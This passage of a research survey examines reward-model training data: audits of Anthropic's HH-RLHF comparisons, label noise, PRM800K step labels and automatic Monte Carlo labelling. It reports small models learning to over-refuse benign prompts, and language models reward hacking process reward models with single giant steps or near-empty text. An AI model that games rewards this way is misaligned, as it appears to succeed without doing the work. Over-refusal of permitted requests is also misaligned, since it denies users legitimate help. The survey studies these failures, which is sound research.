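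Simple arithmetic helps explain this. Suppose 80% of people would choose response A over response B. If 30% of the labels are swapped at random, A still wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. The reward model gives A a lower probability of winning but still ranks it first. In Shen and colleagues' models, predicted probabilities likewise moved towards 50% without crossing it. The argument doesn't extend to biases that workers share.

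Predictions from reward models trained on the HH data moved towards 50% more quickly than those for most of the other data, which suggested to Shen and colleagues that the HH labels were noisier to begin with. The two responses in each HH pair were also far more alike than those in UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated judgements. A plain Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters kept 79% of its original accuracy when 30% of the HH labels were swapped. The chat version kept 93%, but Meta had already used part of the HH data to train it, and such overlap makes it harder to test either the model or the dataset cleanly.

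More data did not make up for a poorer match with the task. PKU-SafeRLHF gave the best results in the safety category of RewardBench, a common test of reward models, and training on 10,000 of its pairs worked better than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Anthropic's attack prompts had helped start the line of work that produced PKU-SafeRLHF, and the improvement came from new answers and judgements.

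### Step labels for open verifiers

Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K "to support related research", and its labels let outsiders train process reward models without hiring doctoral students to label the data. One result is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, an open mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba that was further trained on OpenAI's labels.

Researchers who want to avoid human labels altogether now measure their models against this one. *FreePRM* (2025) trains a process reward model without step labels, using only whether whole solutions are right, and its model comes within a few points of the Qwen model at finding errors. The method didn't need PRM800K, but readers can see how much accuracy is lost without human labels only because there is a public model trained on them.

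*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes a verifier that writes out its reasoning about each step before giving a verdict. Trained on only about 8,000 step labels, or 1% of PRM800K, it beat conventional verifiers trained on the full set. The advantage held on science questions and programming problems as well as mathematics, so it doesn't seem to come from familiarity with OpenAI's problems. A team could plausibly have paid for 8,000 labels itself, but the full set needed for the comparison would have been harder to afford.

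The experiments test how well these verifiers find mistakes or pick better answers, but not OpenAI's safety argument for process supervision.

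## Do Anthropic's comparisons measure helpfulness and harm?

Most projects that used Anthropic's comparisons accepted the labels without checking them. Chehbouni and colleagues read the "chosen" version of about 4,200 conversations from the harmless half of HH-RLHF and judged only 11.8% of them acceptable. The other 88% aren't necessarily mislabelled, because a chosen reply only has to be less harmful than the alternative. Many of the problems with the HH data arise when people forget that the labels are relative.

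### What the auditors read

The auditors looked through 400 conversations for recurring kinds of reply, settled on three categories, and then labelled a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 chosen conversations in the harmless half. They only checked how the assistant dealt with the request, and didn't question the workers' ideas of harm, which Anthropic had left undefined.

| Category | Share | What the assistant did |
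|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the request was harmful and gave advice |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Did no harm because it failed: misunderstood, repeated the question, asked for more detail or wrote nonsense |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answered the harmful request or expressed a harmful opinion about a group |

In one acceptable conversation, a worker calls old people dirty and a burden on society. The assistant replies that this sounds a little unfair and offers to talk it over. In an unhelpful one, a worker asks for perverse words and receives a template with an empty slot where the word should be, a reply that is harmless only because the model malfunctioned.

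The harmful category is the easiest to misread. In one pair, a worker claims to be a detective without leads who wants somebody to frame for a murder, perhaps a homeless man with no alibi. In the rejected reply, the assistant suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. In the chosen reply, it asks whether the detective is sure, and then whether there are any other homeless friends to pick from. A conscientious worker could call the second reply less harmful, so the label may well be right. The 43.7% roughly measures how often workers had no good reply to choose, rather than how often they chose wrongly.

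Some of the requests weren't attacks. The auditors used a clustering program to sort the workers' prompts into ten groups. Nine covered recognisable harms such as theft, drugs, racist language and breaches of privacy. The auditors labelled the tenth "irrelevant". It includes a question about whether time only flows forward and another about what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset doesn't record severity, so a pair about alphabet soup has the same weight in training as one about a violent crime.

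### How "less bad" turns into "good"

Training a reward model on the detective's pair is not a problem in itself, because the model uses both replies and learns only that one should score above the other.

The meaning changes when somebody uses the chosen reply on its own. Before DPO, developers usually fine-tune the model on the chosen replies, and the loss at that stage is simply

−log p(chosen)

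Fine-tuning on only the chosen replies makes each of them more likely, whether it was the better of two good answers or the less harmful of two bad ones. By the audit's count, a model trained this way on the harmless half learns from harmful replies in 43.7% of the examples and from failures in another 44.5%. Anyone who labels the chosen conversations "safe" to train a safety classifier likewise treats the better of two replies as a good one.

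Reward models have a subtler version of the problem, because they must also score replies that no worker compared. Suppose workers often prefer "I'm sorry, I don't understand" to a racist joke but rarely compare it with a thoughtful refusal. Their choices give good evidence that the confused reply should score above the joke, but very little about how it should score against the refusal. A language model trained against those scores may then get a high reward for saying it doesn't understand.

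### What three small models learned

To find out what the data teach in practice, the auditors trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, an open model from Meta. They deliberately chose old models. Newer ones have usually had safety training already, which would have made it hard to tell which habits came from Anthropic's data. Each model had one pass of fine-tuning on chosen replies and then two passes of DPO, with the settings that Rafailov and colleagues had used. The auditors repeated this with three versions of the data:

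- **helpful only**, the 118,263 helpful training pairs;
- **full**, all 160,800 training pairs;
- **filtered**, the 154,076 pairs that remain after deleting every pair whose prompt contains one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

They tested the models on XSTest, a public collection of 250 safe prompts that can look dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts. Each model answered each prompt 25 times, and a program searched the answers for stock refusal phrases.

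| Base model | Prompts | Helpful only | Full | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Safe | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| | Unsafe | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Safe | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| | Unsafe | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Safe | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| | Unsafe | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

The harmless half of the data taught the models to refuse. After training on the full data, they refused unsafe prompts about two to three times as often as safe ones, but they also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe prompts.

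The wording of the refusals appears to come from the conversations that the auditors had read. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on helpful data attempted an answer. The one trained on the full data apologised, said it didn't understand and asked for the question again. It gave much the same reply to someone who wanted to replicate the effects of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs. GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on helpful data alone.

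A second test measured how refusal rates varied with the group named in a prompt. The auditors took 25 safe prompts from XSTest about absurd forms of discrimination against real groups and inserted each of the 50 identity terms. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the time when the prompt mentioned African Americans and 88% when it mentioned Hispanic people. The rate was 20% for "older" and 30% for "young".

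The prompts in the dataset may explain this. Words like "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpful half, where people ask about cooking and holidays. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless half, where workers were trying to provoke the assistant into saying something vile. A model can easily learn from this to associate certain groups with harmful content. It would still learn the association if every label were correct, because the problem is where the words occur.

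The auditors tested this explanation directly by deleting the pairs with identity terms, which made up only 4% of the data. This lowered GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts by ten points and reduced refusals for almost all of the identity terms, but it hardly changed Pythia's behaviour on XSTest. All three models also refused fewer unsafe prompts. The auditors did not intend the filtered set to be an improved dataset.

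### How much weight the audit can bear

The people who wrote the paper also labelled the conversations, and usually only one of them read each conversation. To check their labels, they labelled 400 conversations twice. The totals were close, with 162 harmful conversations in one pass and 170 in the other. (The second set of totals adds up to 413, not 400, so at least one of the published figures is wrong.) Agreement on individual conversations was much weaker. Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to the one in Anthropic's red-team study, was 0.50, which with these proportions means the two labels matched about 70% of the time.

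The two auditors disagreed, for example, about a reply in which the assistant wished that Black Lives Matter would pursue its goals less confrontationally. One called the reply harmful and the other called it acceptable. Such disagreements mostly cancelled out in the totals, so the three percentages are more reliable than any single judgment. But they could still reflect a standard that both auditors shared and other readers would reject.

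The auditors also trained a classifier on their labels, and it gave similar proportions across the whole harmless half. This adds little evidence, since the classifier learned from the same judgements and was right on only 52% of the acceptable conversations.

The refusal rates need more caution because the program counted phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a model that apologised for not understanding could count as refusing. The figures are therefore a poor measure of principled refusal, though somebody with an ordinary question about contracts gets no answer in either case. The identity rates are based on only 25 sentence patterns, and some of the differences between groups may come from associations GPT-2 learned from web text. The tendency to refuse must have come from the harmless half of the comparisons, because the same model hardly ever refused when trained without it.

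None of the three models has more than three billion parameters. Bai and colleagues found that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness shrank as reward models grew, so a large model might learn something less crude from the same pairs. The percentages are best read as results for small models trained on this data.

The harmless comparisons did reduce one kind of harm, even though most of the chosen replies were poor examples to imitate. The auditors gave the models the openings of sentences from the web and used a classifier to detect toxic continuations. For toxic openings, GPT-2's chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 54% with helpful-only training to 16% with the full data. For the other two models, it fell from 65% to 44% and from 60% to 49%.

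Good replies are also scarce in BeaverTails, where, according to the audit, 45% of the preferred answers were harmful by the dataset's own safety labels. Those labels at least let users identify the harmful answers.

### Why another study called 94% harmless

Revel and colleagues seem to contradict the audit directly. They used GPT-4 Turbo to tag every reply in the training pairs, and it marked 94.2% of the chosen replies as harmless. By the audit's figures, at most 56.3% of chosen replies are harmless, even if every confused reply is counted as harmless.

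Much of this gap comes from the denominators. The audit covers only the "harmless half", which is not really a half. It has 42,537 of the 160,800 training pairs, or 26.5%. If 43.7% of its chosen replies are harmful, and no chosen reply in the helpful part is, then the harmful share of the whole dataset is

0.265 × 43.7% ≈ 11.6%

GPT-4 Turbo's tags put it at 5.8%. What looked like a gap of 38 points is now one of about six.

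Changing the denominator does not close the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's result and the auditors'. Even if every harmful reply GPT-4 Turbo found were in the harmless subset, the share there would be 22% (5.8% / 0.265), half of what the auditors found.

The rest probably comes from the definitions of harmlessness. Revel and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the last reply was harmless "to the human" in the conversation. Helping a detective frame a homeless man greatly harms the man, but not the detective who asked. Similarly, an insult about a group may not harm the user who requested it. The auditors instead asked whether the assistant had complied with the request, which is closer to what most people mean by a safe assistant.

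The two studies agree better on refusals. GPT-4 Turbo classed only 4.8% of chosen replies as refusals. Even if all of them were in the harmless half, they would make up only 18% of it, so the auditors' low figure for acceptable replies is believable.

The same tags are the most direct evidence of whether the comparisons measure what Anthropic wanted. GPT-4 Turbo marked 10.5% of the rejected replies as harmful, nearly twice the rate for chosen ones, and 78.2% of the chosen replies as helpful, compared with 70.3% of the rejected. Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither is large. In 73% of the pairs, the two replies had identical tags for both helpfulness and harmfulness.

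Those are yes-or-no tags, so two helpful replies can differ a lot in quality and still get the same tag. Some of the pairs really are close, though, which fits Shen and colleagues' finding that the replies in HH pairs are unusually alike.

### Wrong labels and honest disagreement

Some labels are simply mistakes. Mauck and Mueller (2023), in *Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs*, describe a pair in which a user asks how to make a piñata. The rejected reply gives instructions, while the chosen one only describes what a piñata is. They found the pair with their company's data-cleaning software, which the post advertises, and they don't estimate how common such mistakes are.

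In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (2023), Zhu, Wang and colleagues examined 11 datasets for detecting unsafe text and estimated an average error rate of 6.16%. Anthropic's two datasets had the highest rates, with 15.11% for the harmless data and 12.36% for the red-team transcripts. BeaverTails had 6.96%.

Their method relies on the assumption that similar texts should have the same true label. Suppose that a random 10% of labels are wrong. Two similar texts will have matching labels if both labels are right or both are wrong, which happens

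0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the time. Somebody who sees 82% agreement between neighbours can work backwards to an error rate of 10% without knowing a single true label. Zhu and colleagues use groups of three neighbours, which lets the error rate differ between safe and unsafe texts. The program then ranks texts by how badly their labels fit those of their neighbours, and flags as many as the estimate says are wrong.

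The 15% is hard to interpret for Anthropic's comparisons because the files don't label any reply as harmless. They only mark replies as chosen or rejected, so Zhu and colleagues must have turned a relative label into an absolute one. In their example of an error, the assistant gives advice on drugging somebody in a bar. The program changes the label from harmless to harmful, which correctly describes the conversation, but Anthropic's worker may only have found it less harmful than the alternative. Some of these "errors" are therefore relative judgments read as absolute ones, as in the detective example.

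The assumption about neighbours is also doubtful here, because the two conversations in an HH pair are often the same until the last reply. If both are in the data, the nearest neighbour of a harmless conversation may be the harmful one from the same pair.

The figure for the red-team transcripts is a little easier to accept. In the example there, a worker asks for help with a plan, the assistant asks what kind of help, and the label is "harmful". The program's correction to "harmless" looks sensible. But people didn't check all of the flagged items in either dataset. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that people confirmed only 42% of the errors a different algorithm had flagged in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Experts then found errors in 16% of the images it had not flagged. An algorithm can therefore flag many correct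 labels and miss many wrong ones, and the overall error rate may be higher than its count suggests.

One way to check Anthropic's comparisons is to have new people judge the same pairs of replies. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, took 360 helpful and 360 harmless pairs from Anthropic's data and recruited 33 students from a graduate computer science course. Two students judged each pair, and they could say that neither reply was better. The two students gave the same verdict on 59% of the pairs and picked opposite replies on 19%. On the remaining 22%, only one of them had a preference.

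Two people choosing at random, with the students' mix of answers, would match about 36% of the time, so 59% is roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Anthropic's own check found 63% agreement against a chance level of 50%, which is about a quarter of the way. Shen and colleagues cite higher agreement for other projects, with 76% for OpenAI's summaries and 73% for InstructGPT.

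The students had less guidance than Anthropic's workers. Their instructions asked them to judge "quality" without defining it, so one student might choose an obliging answer to a nasty question and another might reject it. The study is therefore better evidence of how ambiguous the pairs are than of how many mistakes Anthropic's workers made.

Its most awkward result is that the same students often disagreed with themselves. They also scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, at a different time, and the better-scoring reply, or the tie, matched their direct choice only 60% of the time. Few items were difficult in both formats, so removing a small set of bad pairs would not leave the rest clean.

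### When noise cancels out

Noise does the most obvious damage in a test. Suppose that 25% of the labels in a test set are the wrong way round. A perfect reward model ranks every pair correctly, disagrees with the wrong labels and scores 75%. More generally, if random errors reverse a share *e* of the labels, a model with true accuracy *a* will score

a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

Anthropic's final reward model matched 74% of the workers' choices on held-out pairs from the base round. That score alone doesn't show whether the model was mediocre or nearly perfect, because its true accuracy depends on how many of the workers' choices were wrong. Its accuracy would be 74% if none were wrong, 80% if 10% were, and 98% if 25% were.

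Label noise also makes models look more alike. If a fraction e of the labels is reversed, the true difference in accuracy between two models is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With a quarter of the labels reversed, a ten-point lead appears as five points. Two training methods can therefore look equally good on the HH test pairs even when one is clearly better.

Random errors do less harm in training, where they weaken a majority preference without reversing it. If a quarter of the labels are reversed, a 90% preference for a polite refusal over a rude one shrinks to 70%, and the score gap falls from 2.2 to 0.85. The main drawback is that training needs more data, because a signal half as strong takes about four times as many pairs to estimate equally well.

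On UltraFeedback, Shen and colleagues found that reversing 30% of the labels even cut the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the models had been overconfident. But random reversals resemble slips like the piñata example more than mistakes that people make for the same reason.

If workers tend to prefer a confused apology to a careful explanation, perhaps because it is quicker to read, then collecting more of their judgements will only reinforce that bias in the reward model. Similarly, another 40,000 attacks from the same workers would probably repeat the pattern in identity terms that trained GPT-2 to refuse questions about African Americans.

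In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that inconsistencies in people's judgments are often not random. They draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They couldn't test this on the most widely used preference datasets, because the same person rarely judges the same reply twice in them, so they used PRISM and PluriHarms, which collect numerical ratings.

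In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which is unlikely to reflect changing values. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. For prompts that meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

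The less consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, so their inconsistencies would not cancel out in the average as random ones would. Dropping these raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ordinary averaging would therefore make some content look safer than the more consistent raters thought it was.

That finding is important if it holds, but some of the link between consistency and severity could be a product of the rating scale. Someone who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The paper's abstract also describes the 13 points as the shift that filtering produces, but if the two groups were of equal size, dropping one would move the average by only about half that.

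It is also uncertain how far this applies to Anthropic's pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two replies can be easier than rating one, especially if one is plainly better. But the students agreed with one another about equally well when choosing directly and when scoring replies separately, which gives some reason to doubt that the format helps much. The HH data can't settle the matter because they include no repeated judgements.

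### Did cleaning the labels help?

Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-2 and BERT, another older language model, became markedly better at detecting unsafe text after training on the corrected labels. That is useful for a moderation tool, which has to classify text as safe or unsafe, but it doesn't show that a reward model trained on corrected HH pairs would produce a better assistant.

When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the roughly 13% of items on which the students differed most, kappa for the students' choices rose from 0.40 to 0.64. A rise was almost inevitable, since they had removed the largest disagreements. The students' agreement with their own scores, which didn't have to improve, rose only from 60% to 62%, so dropping the difficult items helped less than the change in kappa suggests.

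Shen and colleagues tried training reward models on only the pairs whose replies differed most. For a model with 350 million parameters, these pairs often gave better results than a random sample of the same size. For models with a billion or more parameters, the selection made little difference, apparently because they could also learn from pairs with similar replies.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether removing inconsistent workers improves reward models. Removing them would require each worker to judge a few items more than once. They suggest that even a small set of repeats would help, which is much cheaper than having two people judge everything. Adding those repeats to HH-RLHF now would require finding new judges.

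These repairs can't fix pairs in the harmless half where both replies are harmful. Both replies in the detective's pair, for example, help to frame an innocent man. Someone cleaning the data can reverse the label or delete the pair, but a good answer would have to come from a person or a better model.

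## Did human step labels keep their value?

OpenAI's step labels avoid much of the ambiguity in Anthropic's comparisons, since two graduate students will rarely disagree about whether a step such as 3 × 6 = 16 is correct. Their drawback is that paying graduate students to label steps is expensive. Less than seven months after OpenAI released PRM800K, other researchers were labelling steps without paying people to read them. By January 2025, the best open process reward model (PRM) was one trained only on automatic labels.

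### Labelling a step by what comes after it

*Monte Carlo labelling* is cheap because it needs only a language model and problems with known answers. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave a model, called the completer, a solution up to a certain step and had it finish the solution several times. A program then checked the final answers. If the step is sound, some of the continuations should reach the right answer. The step's *soft* label is the share of continuations that do, and its *hard* label is "correct" if at least one does.

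In the earlier train ticket example, two adults and three children should pay 42 pounds in total. Suppose the completer writes eight continuations from each step.

| Last step given to the completer | Continuations that reach 42 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The two adults pay 2 × 12 = 24 pounds." | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | Correct |
| "The three children pay 3 × 6 = 16 pounds." | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | Correct |

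After the wrong step, most continuations add 24 and 16 and answer 40. In two others, the completer redoes the multiplication, gets 18 instead of 16, and reaches the correct answer, 42. The wrong step therefore receives a hard label of "correct".

More continuations make this mistake more likely. If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, the chance that the hard label calls the step correct after N continuations is

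1 − 0.9^N

which is 34% for 4 continuations, 57% for 8 and 81% for 16. But a correct step in a very hard problem may also lead to the right answer only one time in ten, and then more continuations make the label *more* reliable. No choice of N suits both cases, and the soft label is about 0.1 in both. What the method really measures is the completer's chance of finishing the problem from that point, which can be low after a true statement and high after a false one.

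Wang and colleagues manually checked 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. With four continuations per step, 86% of the hard labels were right, and accuracy fell as the number of continuations rose. Hard labels were much less accurate on competition problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the human labels in PRM800K's test set and found that only 61% to 67% were right, depending on the completer. Larger completers did no better than small ones.

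Automatic labelling also takes computing time. Generating eight continuations from every step of a 16-step solution makes 128 in total. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number with a binary search for the first error. It tests the middle of the solution, then searches the later half if any continuation succeeds and the earlier half if none does, and repeats. This takes only four tests, or 32 continuations. Without such shortcuts, labelling can take a lot of computing time. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, used about 23,040 hours of A100 processor time to label nearly a million steps of long solutions, the equivalent of running eight of these chips for 120 days.

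### People against programs

In the first comparison, Wang and colleagues used reward models to choose among a LLaMA model's solutions to MATH problems. The reward model trained on their automatic labels did better than one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. They suggested this was because their dataset was four times as large, and because the solutions in PRM800K came from GPT-4 and differ from those of LLaMA models.

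This was a best-of-N test, which only checks whether the chosen solution has the right final answer. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can find the mistake in a solution. Its 3,400 solutions come from 12 open Qwen and Llama models, and the problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two Olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The model under test must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none.

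Even experts found this hard. At least three people with doctoral-level mathematics judged each solution, and they could see the reference answer. The researchers added a fourth and fifth expert if necessary, and discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. The first three experts had agreed on fewer than half of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that remained.

ProcessBench scores models by F1, the harmonic mean of their accuracy on faulty solutions and their accuracy on sound ones, so a model that calls every solution correct scores zero. A reward model that the ProcessBench team trained on PRM800K found the first error in 48.0% of the faulty MATH solutions and passed 90.1% of the sound ones, for an F1 of 62.6.

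Much of the same team, at Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, then compared sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). They trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on labels from each source. One source was a larger Qwen model that judged every step of the solutions.

| Source of the labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Best-of-8 accuracy |
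|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Training on PRM800K's human labels produced the model that was best at finding errors, with the least data. Its advantage was largest on Olympiad problems, although all of PRM800K's labels are on easier MATH problems. Monte Carlo labels did better only on primary-school arithmetic, where the model completing the solution nearly always reaches the right answer after a correct step.

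In the best-of-8 test, the Monte Carlo labels from Qwen's data ranked first and PRM800K fell to third. The differences are small, and none of the four models beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues had a good explanation for the change of order. A strict reward model marks down a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step. It may then choose one with a wrong answer, which best-of-N counts as a failure, so a model that tolerates bad reasoning can score higher. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a faulty step, the model trained on PRM800K found the error 38.2% of the time on average, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data only 3.8%.

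The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human labelling. The judge and the Monte Carlo method labelled the same solutions, so the gap between them is due to the labels. But PRM800K has different problems and solutions, and OpenAI picked many of those solutions because they contained convincing mistakes. That selection may account for part of PRM800K's lead.

### The same labels, very different scores

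Zhang and colleagues' best small model used no human step labels. They collected Monte Carlo labels for about three million samples, had a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters judge the same solutions, and kept only the half where both methods put the first error in the same place. The seven-billion-parameter model trained on these samples reached an F1 of 73.5.

Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, set this result beside several models trained on PRM800K, including their own, PathFinder.

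| Reward model | Step labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llemma-PRM800K | PRM800K | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM800K | 56.5 |
| PathFinder, PRM800K version | PRM800K, plus error types from another model | 65.2 |
| PathFinder, full version | The same, plus about 55,000 solutions from a Mistral model | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Automatic, filtered by agreement | 73.5 |

(Pala and colleagues print 58.5 for the second model, but its four component scores average 56.5, the figure in both Qwen papers.)

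The starting model can affect the score as much as the labels do, so the bottom row alone doesn't show that automatic labels have overtaken human ones. The models in the top two rows both learned from PRM800K, yet they are 18 points apart. That is slightly more than the gap between the Qwen model trained on PRM800K and the one trained on filtered automatic labels. Llemma is an older and weaker starting model, and a reward model can't mark mathematics that it can't do.

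The Qwen model at the bottom also had nearly six times as many training samples as the one trained on PRM800K. It was trained on solutions by Qwen models, which also produced many of the ProcessBench solutions, while the PRM800K model was trained on GPT-4's solutions and tested on those of other models. The Qwen model's "automatic" labels also relied partly on a judge model ten times its size. The result shows that a well-resourced lab no longer needs human step labels to build a good error-finder, but not that a Monte Carlo label is as good as a human one.

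PathFinder benefited more from the human labels, apparently because of how Pala and colleagues prepared them. They used another model to classify the error in each step that people had marked −1 as a calculation error or an inconsistency with earlier steps, and they dropped the sample if the model found no error. PathFinder predicts these error types before it scores the step. This two-stage design adds little, since a version without it still scored 64.9.

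The handling of neutral steps is a more likely cause of the gain. OpenAI's labellers gave 0 to a step that was true but made no progress. The Qwen team counted such steps as correct, while PathFinder, for its final score, counts them as steps that should not earn the reward. Pala and colleagues don't test this difference separately, so its share of the gain is unknown.

The 55,000 Mistral solutions raised the score by another four points, but adding roughly 150,000 more lowered it slightly. A modest sample of a weaker model's mistakes seems to have supplied something that GPT-4's solutions lacked.

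In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) put PRM800K to another use, as source material for a benchmark. They had GPT-4o rewrite the dataset's fully correct solutions to contain particular faults, such as circular reasoning, a missing condition or a confident falsehood. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and nine categories. People scored 83.8, the filtered Qwen model 65.5, Llemma-PRM800K 52.0 and a Math-Shepherd model 47.0. In Pala and colleagues' tests, the PRM800K version of PathFinder scored 65.0, about the same as the Qwen model.

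These scores need careful interpretation because Song and colleagues drew on PRM800K's training set as well as its test set. A reward model trained on PRM800K may have been trained on the original solution, with every step marked correct, before being tested on finding the fault in the altered version. That could help it detect the change or lead it to rate the familiar text as correct.

### What PRM800K's labels leave out

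PRM800K's labels mostly stop at the first error. This was sensible for short solutions, where later steps usually depend on the mistake, but it leaves little material for testing error detection. Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 usable complete solutions in the test set.

The omission is more serious for reasoning models, which write long drafts before answering and often abandon a wrong approach for another. Yang and colleagues collected solutions that all reached the right answer, some free of errors and others containing an error that the model later corrected. They tested whether open PRMs would accept each solution as correct.

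| Reward model | Error-free solutions accepted | Self-corrected solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

A strict marker might reasonably reject a solution with a wrong step, so not every rejection here is a fault. It is a fault when a reward model keeps giving low scores after the error has been corrected. Yang and colleagues wrote labelling rules for this case that mark a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and as right if it corrects the mistake or starts afresh without error. A reasoning model applied the rules to 1.7 million samples.

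Yang and colleagues' reward model reached an ordinary F1 of 0.828 on steps from long solutions. Models trained on PRM800K and on Math-Shepherd's labels both got 0.758, so human labels no longer had the large advantage they had shown on ProcessBench. Both models let too many wrong steps through. The PRM800K model also chose worse solutions. In a best-of-64 test on MATH-500, it got 71.2% of problems right, against 75.8% for the Math-Shepherd model and 81.6% for Yang and colleagues' model.

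PRM800K's subject matter has also dated. It covers school competition math problems that an early GPT-4 often got wrong. By January 2025, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 92.8% of the MATH-500 problems. Labels showing how a model goes wrong on such problems are of limited use to developers whose models now solve nearly all of them.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded only the answer

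DeepSeek, the company behind that reasoning model, had considered PRMs and decided against them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a first version, R1-Zero, with rewards from simple rules. The model earned one reward if its final answer matched the key or its program passed the tests, and another for putting its reasoning in the right place. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

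DeepSeek had three objections to PRMs. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a model trained against a PRM will inevitably engage in *reward hacking*, finding ways to score well without reasoning better. Retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more compute and complicates the rest of the training process.

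PRM800K only partly resolves the second objection and does not resolve the third. Its labels are fixed, while the model in training keeps changing. *Math-Shepherd* contains an early example of this problem. Training with step-by-step rewards raised a Mistral model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using an outcome reward model (ORM). Before this training, the step-level reward model was better than majority voting at choosing among the Mistral model's solutions. Afterwards it was worse, with 41.1% right against 42.3% on MATH-500. Wang and colleagues thought it was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model.

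*Stop Summation* (2025) gives examples of reward hacking against a PRM. In one set-up, the language model learned to put its whole solution into one very long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. In another, it wrote almost nothing, and the PRM gave high scores to meaningless text. Adding a reward for checkable answers helped. But when the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards, the run collapsed at training step 365 even with this reward.

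DeepSeek's decision is weaker evidence against process supervision than it might seem. The company gives no figures for its failed attempt to use PRMs and says the failure doesn't prove they can't work. It still found them useful for choosing among finished answers and for guiding a search. OpenAI had compared learned process and outcome reward models, and DeepSeek rejected both for reasoning tasks in favor of a program that checks answers against a key.

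For tasks without an answer key, DeepSeek returned to learned rewards. It trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs and another for safety on 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

Checking only the answer rewards solutions that get it right despite a faulty step. Among solutions with the right answer, Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The share rises steeply with difficulty, though these solutions came from open models of 2024 and stronger models may do better. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that answer-only rewards encourage models to guess an answer and then verify it, since a guess sometimes earns the reward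 and giving up never does. It proposes penalising the process during training, but hasn't tested whether the rewards cause the behaviour.

### Repairing the automatic labels

Most of the later work tries to make automatic labels less noisy. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, first measured how often the completer solved each problem from scratch. On problems it rarely solved, the completer tended to place the first error too early, because it failed even after correct steps. Strong completers placed the first error too late on problems they could solve easily, because they repaired it and still reached the right answer.

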